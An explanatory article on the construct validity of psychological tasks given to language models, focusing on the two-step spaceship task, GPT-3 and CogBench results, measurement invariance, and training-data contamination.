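# Construct validity of human cognitive tasks given to language models

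## What makes a cognitive task valid, and why are language models a hard case?

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a test score as a measure of a construct, which is psychologists' term for a property that nobody can observe directly. Examples of constructs are working memory and the tendency to plan ahead rather than repeat whatever action was rewarded last time. The idea of construct validity dates from the 1950s and was developed for tests of people. It now matters for language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next word, because researchers give them tasks designed for humans and animals and describe the results in the same psychological terms.

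In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 a short text game. On each round, GPT-3 picked one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flew to its own planet but strayed to the other one three times in ten, and on arrival GPT-3 traded with an alien for treasure or junk. The game is a version of the two-step task, which psychologists built to separate two kinds of learning. Model-free learning raises or lowers the value of an action according to the reward that followed it. Model-based learning relies on the learner's own model of the game, which represents where each action leads and what those places are worth. The two kinds of learning lead to different choices after a ship strays and the learner finds treasure. A model-free learner goes back to the same ship, while a model-based learner tends to switch to the ship that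 normally flies to that planet. Over 200 runs of 20 rounds, GPT-3 became less likely to take the same ship again after such a flight. Binz and Schulz concluded that it "relies on a deliberate model-based approach".

### From choices to a claim about planning

That conclusion contains three inferences: from behaviour to a score, from the score to a construct, and from the construct to behaviour that nobody has tested.

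Binz and Schulz scored GPT-3 by counting how often it repeated its choice of ship after each kind of flight and reward. *CogBench* (2024), a battery of human tasks for language models, later reduced choices in the same game to a single number called model-basedness. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call the rule that maps a model's output onto a human measure a "linking hypothesis", and they warn that a close match under one rule can disappear under another. The choice of rule changed the result when Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of 13 human tasks to 54 language models. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored .714. For 41 of the models, confidence stated in words scored .569, which is worse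 than people, while the probability the same models assigned to their chosen answers scored .763, which is slightly better.

Construct validity mainly concerns the inference from score to construct. Planning would produce GPT-3's pattern of switching, but so could other things, such as a memory of published descriptions of the task.

A psychological label is useful because it supports predictions about untested behaviour. Binz and Schulz could check one such prediction in their own data. They gave GPT-3 the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to all three puzzles, and Binz and Schulz acknowledged that this conflicts with the word "deliberate". Three famous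 puzzles are weak evidence against the label, but the one prediction Binz and Schulz drew from it failed.

### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that explaining what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called these laws a nomological network. The laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observables, or constructs with each other. Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If further studies found that the scores correlated .45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, these results would support the anxiety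 interpretation and make the ambition interpretation much less plausible. Cronbach and Meehl thought that even with such support, a researcher could adopt a construct but not show it to be correct.

By this standard, the spaceship result confirms only one prediction. A system that plans should also stop choosing a ship once the treasure at its usual destination loses its value, and it should plan just as well in a game about trains. It should also resist the tempting wrong answers in the Cognitive Reflection Test, but that prediction failed. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a failed prediction does not show where the fault lies. Here it could be the game, the puzzles, or the assumption that planning and resisting a tempting answer go together.

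Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane took a different view. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes Messick as treating validity as a property of the inferences people draw from a test, not of the test itself. A researcher therefore has to argue for a particular interpretation of the scores. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists the kinds of evidence used in such an argument: whether the items cover the construct, whether test takers go through the expected process, whether the answers relate to one another as expected, how the scores relate to other variables, and what consequences follow from using the scores.

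On this account, stronger claims need more evidence. The claim "GPT-3's choices under this prompt fit the planning pattern" needs little beyond the data, but "GPT-3 plans" also needs evidence that the text game poses the same problem as the original experiment and that no simpler strategy leads to the same choices. Using the score to predict how a model will behave as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer requires evidence from such tasks. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that the approach offers little help in clarifying the construct itself, so a researcher can check every step in the argument and still have only a vague idea of what "planning" means.

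Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other tests are then irrelevant, and validation means studying how the attribute produces the score. For GPT-3, this means something inside the system must represent which ship flies where, and changing this representation must change the choices. Binz and Schulz used GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which did not let them examine its inner workings, so their experiment could not determine whether these conditions held.

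Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models. Researchers who study the internals of these systems have mostly isolated mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition, and have not yet found one for a broad ability like reasoning. Building a rich network is also easier than with people, since researchers can give a model any number of tests. This is a good practical argument, especially for a loose construct like reasoning. It works less well for "model-based", because that term is defined by a process, the use of a representation of where actions lead. Many successful correlations would make it more likely that a model uses such a process but would not show that it does, and Freiesleben grants that this sort of coherence falls short of Borsboom's standard.

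### Reliability, convergence and invariance

On any of these accounts, researchers need some basic statistical evidence, which they often do not report. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 published tests of language models. Of the articles, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown even for people.

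Reliability is the consistency of a score. Lin distinguishes stability over repeated testing, agreement between differently worded versions of a test, and agreement among items that should measure the same thing. Reliability limits validity because random error weakens a score's correlation with any other measure. That correlation cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63 even with a perfectly measured criterion.

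With language models, stability over repeated testing is easy to get and proves little. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so it gives nearly the same answer every time. Binz and Schulz ran GPT-3 at temperature zero. Agreement between differently worded versions of a task is harder to achieve. Lin describes a case in which changing the answer labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences.

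A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing. Convergent evidence consists of correlations between tests that should measure the same construct, and discriminant evidence consists of weak correlations between tests that should not. Hou and colleagues examined both in 345 people and 54 language models. For convergent evidence, they compared two working-memory tasks, repeating digits and spotting a letter that matches one shown a few steps earlier. Scores on the two tasks correlated .317 in people and .076 in models. The model scores had reliabilities of at least .972, so noise cannot explain the gap. For discriminant evidence, they compared digit repetition with the Stroop task, in which one names a colour and ignores a conflicting word. This correlation was .06 in people and .44 in models, probably in part because larger models tend to do better on most of the tasks. These are individual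 pairs of tasks, and when Hou and colleagues compared how strongly tasks cluster by construct in people and in models, the result was too uncertain to establish a difference. Still, these data give no grounds for assuming that a language model's "working memory" score on one task predicts its score on another.

Comparing people with models also requires measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to its construct in the same way in both populations. Formally, P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ), where X is the score, θ is the level of the construct and g is the population. Test takers with the same level of the construct then have the same probability of getting any given score, whichever population they come from. Suppose a teacher gives two classes the same 20 arithmetic problems, written out in English, and both classes average 12. The pupils in one class read English fluently and missed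 eight problems because they could not do the sums. The pupils in the other class are new to English and could do all 20 sums, but misread eight of the questions. A teacher who relied on the scores would wrongly conclude that the two classes are equally good at arithmetic.

Hou and colleagues gave language models a standard memory test in which people hear 16 words and recall as many as they can, five times over. People recalled 7.20 words on the first attempt and gained about 1.5 with each repetition. Language models produced 13.50 words on the first attempt and then got slightly worse. The written list stayed in the models' context throughout, so their scores reflect copying more than memory. Lin concludes more broadly that "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean", because the groupings of items found in people's answers to personality questionnaires fit language models'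 answers poorly.

### How a language model takes a test

A language model contains adjustable values called weights; GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text so that the model better predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers then usually adjust the weights further in post-training, for example toward answers that human raters prefer. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

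The context does vary. This is the text that the model receives in a session, including its own earlier answers. A few worked examples in the context can be enough for a model to continue the pattern with a new case. This is called in-context learning, and it changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. If GPT-3 learned anything during the spaceship game, it learned it in this way.

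Researchers turn experiments into text in a fairly standard way. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), a study of choices between slot machines, each prompt contains an introduction to the task, a history of earlier observations and a question about the next choice. The prompt for the two-step task in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) begins by describing the model as an optimal reinforcement learning agent, which may affect its choices. It then describes the model as "playing a little game" and lists past episodes in short sentences: you pick right, you see an orange, you pick left, you get 6 points. To run trials one at a time, a program sends the model the text, reads its choice, computes the result, adds both to the text and sends it again.

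A person in the laboratory has to remember earlier rounds, whereas the model has them all in its context. That context includes the model's own earlier choices, so they can influence its next one. In a slot-machine task, Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 favoured whichever option it had already seen more often. They attributed this partly to its training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. The two-step score is based on repeated choices, so this habit affects it. However, the conclusion about planning depends on GPT-3 responding differently to usual and stray flights, and the habit alone would not produce that difference.

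Many newer models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer, which can change results considerably. In the letter-matching task, only the three models that Hou and colleagues ran with such reasoning did better than people at telling true matches from near misses. Shah and colleagues advise caution about treating the passage as a record of how the model reached its answer. The written reasons can leave out what led to the answer, and in some cases researchers have found the answer in a model's internal activity before the reasoning began.

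### How models differ from the original participants

Psychologists validated these tasks on people and animals, and a language model differs from both in four ways that bear on the scores.

Language models are trained on text that describes the tasks. Binz and Schulz turned to games with freshly generated trials partly because GPT-3's training text probably included the classic puzzles. New trials do not remove the difficulty, since the designs and the usual findings are also in print. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B ignored a unanimous majority that gave a wrong answer, but conformed when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment behind the set-up.

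A language model also receives every task as text, whose exact form can matter, whereas a person may see a screen or hear a voice. Hou and colleagues had to replace coloured ink with colour labels and drop time limits and reaction times, which account for much of the difficulty in several of the original tasks.

Some tasks also assume that the experimenter has shaped the participant's behaviour before the test begins. In outcome devaluation, for instance, the experimenter trains the participant to perform an action for a reward, makes the reward worthless and then checks whether the participant still performs the action. A language model that reads about such training in its context has not undergone it. Its own training consisted of predicting words in a fixed body of text, which has little in common with how people learn by acting and seeing what happens.

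Finally, nobody knows in any detail what process produces a language model's answers. Shah and colleagues note that the parts of a language model do not correspond neatly to constructs such as working memory, and that two systems can give similar answers through different internal computations. In the spaceship game, for example, a system could follow a rule with four entries: after a usual flight, keep the ship if it brought treasure and change if it brought junk; after a stray flight, do the opposite. This system would score as model-based without representing either planet.

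## What does the two-step task measure, and how have language models scored on it?

The spaceship game that GPT-3 played is adapted from a task that 17 people did in a brain scanner. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) studied a signal in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, that neuroscientists had linked to model-free learning. To test whether the signal is unaffected by the structure of a task, they needed a task in which planning and simple reinforcement lead to different choices.

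### The original experiment

Each trial had two stages. A participant first chose between two options, which Daw and colleagues labelled with Tibetan characters so that the labels would suggest nothing. The choice led to one of two states, which differed in colour. One option led to the first state 70% of the time and the second state 30% of the time, and the other option did the reverse. Psychologists call the 70% route a common transition and the 30% route a rare transition. The participant then chose between two options in that state and earned either a coin or nothing. In the spaceship version, the first-stage options are ships, the states are planets and the second-stage options are aliens.

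The transition probabilities never changed, but each of the four second-stage options had its own probability of reward, which drifted over time. After every trial, the computer added a random amount to each reward probability, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.025, and kept them all between 0.25 and 0.75. Participants therefore had to keep learning which option was currently best. Each new reward also let the experimenters observe how a second-stage reward changed the next first-stage choice.

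The simplest analysis of the data uses the stay probability, which is the chance that a participant repeats the first-stage choice of the previous trial. It compares trials according to whether they paid and whether the transition was common or rare. The model-free pattern is what statisticians call a main effect of reward: a reward makes staying more likely, whatever the transition. The model-based pattern is an interaction between reward and transition: a reward makes staying more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one. A regression estimates both effects at once:

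log-odds of staying = b0 + b1·reward + b2·transition + b3·(reward × transition)

Reward is +1 for a coin and −1 for no coin, and transition is +1 if common and −1 if rare. The coefficient b1 measures the model-free pattern, b3 measures the model-based pattern, and b0 measures a general tendency to repeat the last choice.

As a group, the 17 people showed both patterns, with a significant main effect of reward (p < 10⁻⁸) and a significant interaction (p < 5 × 10⁻⁵). They also tended to repeat their previous choice whether or not it had earned a reward. Individually, the effect of reward was reliably positive in 14 people, the interaction in 10, and both in seven.

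### Weighing the two kinds of learning

Stay probabilities take account of only one previous trial, although a learner's choice depends on many. Daw and colleagues therefore also fitted a model that follows the value of every option through the whole experiment. It combines two estimates of what a first-stage option is worth:

Q = w·Q_MB + (1 − w)·Q_MF

Q_MB is the model-based value and Q_MF is the model-free value. The weight w ranges from 0 for a purely model-free learner to 1 for a purely model-based one.

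A single trial shows how this works. For simplicity, suppose each planet has just one value, the learner's estimate of the chance of finding treasure there. All values start at 0.5. The learner takes ship X, which usually flies to planet X, but the ship strays to planet Y, where the learner finds treasure worth 1. The value of planet Y moves toward the reward at a learning rate of 0.5:

new value = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

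A planner now works out what each ship is worth from where it tends to go:

- Ship X: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- Ship Y: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675

The planner switches to ship Y. A model-free learner credits the treasure to the ship it took, so its estimate for ship X rises to 0.75 and its estimate for ship Y stays at 0.5. Putting both learners' estimates into the formula gives Q = 0.75 − 0.175w for ship X and Q = 0.5 + 0.175w for ship Y. Ship X has the higher value unless w, the weight on planning, exceeds 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71, so a learner who gives planning 60% of the weight would still go back to ship X.

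The same arithmetic for all four kinds of trial gives the following values.

| Ship X flies to | Result | Model-based values of X and Y | Model-free values of X and Y | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planet X (common) | treasure | 0.675 and 0.575 | 0.75 and 0.50 | both stay |
| planet Y (rare) | treasure | 0.575 and 0.675 | 0.75 and 0.50 | planner switches, model-free learner stays |
| planet X (common) | junk | 0.325 and 0.425 | 0.25 and 0.50 | both switch |
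| planet Y (rare) | junk | 0.425 and 0.325 | 0.25 and 0.50 | planner stays, model-free learner switches |

Only rare transitions distinguish the two kinds of learning. The exact threshold for w also depends on λ, a parameter that controls how much credit the first choice gets for the final reward. The example gives full credit (λ = 1), but the median estimate of λ for the 17 people was 0.57. At λ = 0.57, ship X's value would rise only to about 0.64, and the learner would switch once w exceeded about 0.59.

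The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the participants fell between 0.29 and 0.59. The mixed model also fitted the group's choices better than either kind of learning alone. The average differs between samples, and *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports a mean w of 0.63 in research on people with alcohol use disorder. It also tested how well the method measures w by simulating learners with known weights and estimating those weights from their choices. The true and estimated weights correlated at 0.82, which is good but leaves some error in any one person's score.

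Two learners with the same weight w can also differ in the interaction b3, because b3 depends on how consistently a learner acts on small differences in value. Suppose two pure planners, both with a w of 1, have the values in the table, so that one ship is always ahead by 0.10. Under the usual choice rule, a hesitant planner might take the better ship 62% of the time and a decisive one 88% of the time. The decisive planner would then show a much stronger interaction. Comparing b3 between two populations therefore partly compares how noisy their choices are.

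### Why psychologists read the score as planning

For people, some evidence for the interpretation comes from brain activity rather than choices. Daw and colleagues expected the striatal signal to reflect only model-free learning, but it also reflected model-based learning. The model-based share of the signal was larger in people whose choices had a higher w (r² = 0.28). This estimate is rough because there were only 17 participants, but it connects w to a different kind of measurement, as Cronbach and Meehl's account requires.

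Planning in this task also depends on memory, because a person must hold information in mind between the first choice and the final result. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), an analysis of what a system needs to perform the task, cites evidence that overloading people's working memory makes their choices less model-based and more model-free. This result is expected if planning takes mental effort, but not obviously if the interaction is a by-product of simple habits.

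However, the score does not measure how well someone plays. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* uses computer simulations to show that planners earn no more than model-free learners in the original task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* also says the original version offers little incentive to plan, and it analyses data from a newer version in which planning earns more reward. A person or language model with a low score on the original task may therefore be able to plan but have no reason to do so.

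### GPT-3's choices

Binz and Schulz presented the game to GPT-3 as a short story with a diary. *CogBench*, which followed their method, prints the wording. The text explains that an alien's chance of providing treasure changes over time and that the goal is to collect as much treasure as possible. The diary then has one line for each earlier day, recording the ship, the planet it reached, the alien, and whether the trade brought treasure or junk. GPT-3 made each choice by completing a sentence, first for the ship and then, after landing, for the alien.

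In each of the 200 games of 20 rounds, the aliens' chances of providing treasure started at random values between 0.25 and 0.75 and then drifted slowly. Binz and Schulz ran two tests on GPT-3's choices of ship:

- After rounds that brought treasure, GPT-3 was less likely to stay if the flight had been a rare one (χ² = 36.53, N = 1,984, p < .001).
- After rounds that brought junk, GPT-3 was more likely to stay if the flight had been a rare one (χ² = 5.17, N = 1,816, p = .023).

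The two sample sizes add up to 3,800, the number of rounds in 200 games that follow another round. Each test therefore compares common with rare flights among rounds with the same result. In their preprint, Binz and Schulz had analysed the same comparisons with t-tests, and the differences were in the same directions (t = −6.16 and t = 2.33).

Binz and Schulz based their model-based reading of GPT-3 on these two results. The tests count against a purely model-free learner, whose choices would not depend on whether the flight was common or rare. They do not show that GPT-3 was a pure planner, because a mixed learner also passes both. At the human median w of 0.39, which gives most of the weight to model-free learning, the values in the table put ship X ahead by 0.19 after a common flight to treasure and by 0.11 after a rare one. After junk, ship X falls behind by 0.19 if the flight was common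 and by 0.11 if it was rare. Like GPT-3, this learner stays more often after common flights when it finds treasure and after rare flights when it finds junk. Distinguishing a planner from a mixed learner requires the main effect of reward or an estimate of w, which neither test provides.

The effects are also small. The type of flight accounts for about 1.8% of the variation in staying after treasure and 0.3% after junk (χ² divided by N). A planner's choices also depend on earlier rounds, so small effects are compatible with planning. But something other than the last flight determined most of GPT-3's choices, and the tests do not identify it.

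To test whether the result depended on the story, Binz and Schulz ran the game again with the same probabilities but a new story, in which a travelling musician flies to mountains on a magic carpet and performs for genies. GPT-3 was again less likely to stay after a rare flight that brought a gold coin (χ² = 20.30, N = 1,974, p < .001). After rounds without a coin, the difference was in the expected direction but not significant (χ² = 1.08, N = 1,826, p = .30). In the first story, the effect had also been strong after rounds with a coin and weak after rounds without one.

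Binz and Schulz also tested whether GPT-3 could use a model of its surroundings in a harder task. They told it which of three substances, A, B and C, were present in 20 wine casks and how the substances affect one another. In one version, A produces both B and C. In the other, B produces A, which produces C. GPT-3 then had to predict how many new casks would contain C if someone added B by hand. Adding B should affect C only in the second version, but GPT-3 gave the same predictions in both. Binz and Schulz concluded that its correct answers in the first version were probably accidental. The wine problem differs from the spaceship game in many ways, so this failure does not refute the model-based interpretation of GPT-3's choices in the game. It does suggest that any model GPT-3 had of where ships go was of little use to it in other tasks.

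### CogBench and the effect of size

*CogBench* extended the comparison to 35 language models, and its published version covers 40. Each model played 100 games of 20 rounds, again at temperature zero. Model-basedness is the interaction coefficient from a regression like the one above, rescaled so that a player who chooses at random scores 0 and the average person scores 1. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored significantly above people. The other commercial models that could solve the task scored at least as high as people.

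Larger models tended to score higher. In a regression across the 35 models, the coefficient for the number of weights was 0.481 ± 0.22 (p < .001). Neither the amount of training text nor whether it included computer code had a clear effect. Prompts that told a model to reason before choosing raised the score.

The evidence on size is weaker than the number of models suggests. *CogBench* lists 24 of the 35 models as versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 that differ in size or later training. The regression allows for this by grouping related models, but the sample still has little variety. The list also puts GPT-4, a high scorer, at 1,760 billion weights, far above the next largest model at 340 billion. The researchers warn that several entries are their best available estimates because companies disclose little about some of these models.

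CogBench also suggests that good performance on the game can indicate model-based behaviour, since the commercial models that did well also had high model-basedness scores. But CogBench describes the task as one in which planners and model-free learners earn the same on average, and if that is true, planning cannot explain the link. More likely, some models keep track of the diary better than others. These models would pick better aliens, which earns more treasure, and react more consistently to the last flight, which strengthens the interaction. Larger models might then score higher through consistency as much as through planning.

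Comparisons between language models and people have the same problem. At temperature zero, a language model acts on even the smallest difference between two options, whereas people's choices are noisy. As with the hesitant and the decisive planner, this can raise the language model's interaction coefficient even if it plans no more than people do. Estimating w with a full model of the choices would separate planning from noise, because such models include a separate parameter for noise. CogBench does not report w for GPT-4 or the other language models. It also acknowledges that nobody had yet shown that language models' scores on its tasks predict their behaviour outside them.

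### What is known about newer models

Few researchers have published two-step scores for the models of 2025 and 2026. The best-documented later experiment, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, used a simpler game and Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, and the researchers chose at random in the first seven rounds so that it would see a range of outcomes. It often found the best sequence of choices, while a smaller version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance. The researchers then compared how well three explanations predicted Llama's choices. Q-learning, a standard model-free method that takes later rewards into account, had the lowest prediction error (2,729), followed by a method that considers only immediate rewards (2,864) and a tendency to repeat earlier choices (5,745).

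The experiment shows that Llama could learn from delayed rewards within a session, but not whether it did so by planning. Each first choice always led to the same place, so there were no rare transitions, and the comparison did not include a planner. The result therefore does not contradict the model-based interpretation of GPT-3.

Much of the work from 2026 instead uses language models to analyse the choices people make in the task. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes new theories of how people play. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) measures how well language models predict a human player's next choice. On three collections of two-step data, the prediction errors are between 0.48 and 0.55, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. A language model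 can predict a planner's choices without planning when it plays the task itself, so these errors don't measure how model-based its own choices are.

Researchers have mostly tested newer models on other human tasks. The 13 tasks that Hou and colleagues gave to 54 models do not include the two-step task. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Mattar and Tomov (2026) compared recent reasoning models with model-free and model-based learning programs on video games whose rules players have to discover. These games are a richer setting for planning, but they do not produce a two-step score.

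The closest evidence on current models comes from Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), who tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2. The models chose repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward were sometimes reversed. They almost always stayed with the same option after a reward, but they switched after a loss much less often than a learner that treats gains and losses alike would. If they played the two-step task this way, they would stay after treasure whether the flight was common or rare, and would mostly stay after junk too. The interaction would be close to zero, and the models would look less model-based than GPT-3. They might not play this way, since the spaceship game gives them a reason to pay attention to where each ship went. Even so, the result makes the upward trend with size in CogBench a poor basis for predicting a current model's score.

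### People and models do not sit the same test

*CogBench* compares language models' scores with people's, but the two groups play under very different conditions, most obviously in the number of trials. Daw and colleagues gave each person 201 trials. The two sets of human data in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) average 250 and 400 trials per person, and participants in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* completed 500 trials of a game with spaceships and aliens. A language model in *CogBench* plays 20 rounds, then starts again with no record of them.

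In 20 rounds, a model sees about six rare flights, only about three of which lead to treasure, so it has little opportunity to learn how often ships stray. The aliens' chances of providing treasure also change little in that time. With the original experiment's step size, they typically change by about 0.11 over 20 rounds, compared with about 0.35 over 200 if nothing limited the drift. A model that settles on a good planet early can therefore often stay with it, while people have to keep revising their estimates.

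People also know more about the game before it begins. The original participants practised for 50 trials with different symbols. The experimenters told them that each first-stage option led mainly to one of the two states and that this would not change, but did not tell them which option led to which state. Later experiments have used similar preparation. In *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact on Decision-Making*, for example, participants received detailed instructions about the fixed transitions and also practised for 50 trials.

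The prompt in *CogBench* reverses this. It includes no practice and no warning that a ship may go to the wrong planet, so a model can discover this only from the diary. But the options are called "the spaceship to planet X" and "the spaceship to planet Y", which reveals each ship's usual destination. People had to learn from experience which option led where, and this is the main thing a planner needs to know. A model only has to find the planet with the treasure and pick the ship with the same letter. To make the test comparable, an experimenter could give the ships arbitrary names and explain in the prompt that each one usually flies to one planet.

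The diary also spares a model the memory load that people carry. A heavier load makes people's choices less model-based, so people might well score higher than they usually do if they could consult a written record. GPT-4's advantage over people could therefore come partly from its diary. A fair comparison would either give people the same diary or leave only the latest round in the model's context, though the second option would remove the earlier rounds the model needs to learn from.

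The original participants had two seconds for each choice and missed the deadline on about two of their 201 trials, whereas a language model has no deadline. People's response times also provide evidence about how they reach a choice. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) uses them in a model in which evidence for each option builds up until the person responds. A language model's response time mostly reflects the length of the text and the speed of the computer, so researchers lose this source of evidence.

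### What counts as a participant?

The 200 games that GPT-3 played contain about as many choices as the original experiment, in which 17 people completed a total of 3,417 trials. But the games are not equivalent to 200 participants, because GPT-3 ran at temperature zero. The games differ mainly because the program draws new flights and treasure each time, which makes the diaries diverge.

Binz and Schulz asked whether GPT-3 should count as one participant, because it is a single model, or as many, because it learned to imitate text by many people. They left the question open, but in another experiment they described 3,200 simulated games as equivalent to data from ten participants, although nothing in GPT-3 separates one of these participants from the next.

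Daw and colleagues allowed every effect to vary from person to person, so their p-values support conclusions about the population from which the 17 people came. The χ² tests on GPT-3 treat each round as a separate observation, although rounds in the same game share a diary. At best, a small p-value shows that GPT-3 would behave similarly in further games with the same prompt. More games would make the estimate of its behavior with that prompt more precise, but would provide no evidence about other prompts or models.

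Random sampling does not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1, as in the Llama experiment, two games with the same diary can continue differently, but both choices come from the same set of probabilities. This variation resembles the variation in one person's choices more than the differences between people. This matters because psychologists use model-basedness largely to compare people, for instance to test whether those with a higher w also have a stronger model-based signal in the brain. A hundred games by GPT-4 provide only one data point for such a comparison.

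For claims about language models in general, it makes sense to treat each model as one participant, but closely related models are not independent. Hou and colleagues account for this by calculating their margins of error from whole families of models, drawn at random from the 23 families in their sample. By that standard, the 24 versions of LLaMA-2 in *CogBench* count for much less than 24 separate participants, and GPT-3's 200 games count as one participant.

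## Could a language model be reproducing what it has read about the task?

The 17 people who first did the two-step task could not have read about it, because Daw and colleagues had not yet published it. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, about nine years later, many articles had described the task, its purpose and the choices that count as planning. A model trained on these articles might reproduce those choices without planning. Outsiders cannot search GPT-3's training text, which contained hundreds of billions of words from the internet and books, to see whether it included them.

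### What may have leaked

A test is contaminated if a model's training text contains material about it. In item contamination, the training text includes the exact questions or stimuli. In paradigm contamination, it describes the task's design, expected results or scoring, even if the trials are new.

| Leaked material | Example from the two-step task | Do new random trials remove the problem? |
|---|---|---|
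| Items | a diary of flights and trades that also appears in the test | yes |
| Design | each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time | no |
| Expected human result | people mix model-based and model-free learning | no |
| Scoring rule | switching ships after a rare flight to treasure counts as planning | no |

These leaks would affect the score in different ways. The prompt in *CogBench* does not warn that ships can stray, but a model that had learned the design in training would not need the warning. A model that reproduced the expected human result would score close to the average person, while one that followed the scoring rule would score well above people, who make the planner's choice only some of the time. GPT-4 did score above people, which imitation of the average person cannot explain. Following the scoring rule could explain it, and so could the lack of randomness in GPT-4's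 choices at temperature zero.

### Memorised questions and memorised scoring

Before turning to the spaceship game, Binz and Schulz encountered the problem of leaked items when they gave 12 classic vignettes (short written scenarios with a question) to GPT-3. It answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. Small changes to the vignettes then led to wrong answers. One vignette shows four cards, marked A, K, 4 and 7, and asks which to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. Memory of the published answer would explain this, but a model that reasons poorly could also make a mistake when the order changes.

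Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured what 21 models knew about four questionnaires on personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They tested knowledge of the wording separately from knowledge of the scoring:

- Given a questionnaire's name and an item's number, models tried to write out the item. On a scale of similarity in meaning, their attempts averaged 0.31. A plain definition of the trait scored 0.32, so the typical model showed no memory of individual items. GPT-5 scored 0.56.
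- Given an item with its key word removed, models supplied the right word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.
- Asked which trait an item measures, models scored 0.94 on average, where 1 is perfect and guessing among five traits gives 0.2.
- Asked to answer so as to obtain a particular score, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points per item on average. Random answers on a five-point scale miss by 1.73.

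The models therefore had much more information about what the questionnaires measure than about how they are worded. Some of this information need not come from the questionnaires, since anyone who knows what extraversion is can tell that an item about being reserved measures it. Rewording the items to avoid contamination leaves this information in place, because the new items still reveal which trait they measure. However, the ability to produce a target score on request does not show that a model does so without being asked.

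### Do computer-generated trials solve the problem?

*CogBench* makes the usual defence of tasks like the spaceship game: a program generates the trials, which minimises concerns about leaked data. But researchers still rely on well-known designs. For example, *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested models that return a single quick decision on 24 tasks, including the two-step task, all taken from published experiments and benchmarks.

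The defence works against item contamination. Each round of the spaceship game has four possible outcomes, because the flight is either common or rare and ends in either treasure or junk. Twenty rounds can produce 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences, even before counting the model's choices, so no model has memorised the right response to each one.

A language model does not need to reproduce what it has read about the task, because the same scoring rule applies to every sequence. Binz and Schulz state the most important part of this rule, which is that planners tend to switch ships after a rare flight to treasure. Anyone who had read this could apply it to a new diary.

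There is evidence that language models can act on descriptions they have seen only in training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text about a fictional chatbot, including the statement that the chatbot speaks German. When they later prompted the model as that chatbot, it answered in German. According to *Social Priors* (2026), models can even adopt claims that the training documents mark as false. In these experiments, however, researchers deliberately trained the models on the descriptions. Some articles about the two-step task among hundreds of billions of words of training text may have a much weaker effect.

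GPT-3 did not follow the published rule strictly. If it had, the type of flight would have accounted for all the variation in its choices after finding treasure, but it accounted for only about 2%. A weak tendency learned from text could produce an effect this small, but so could a small amount of planning.

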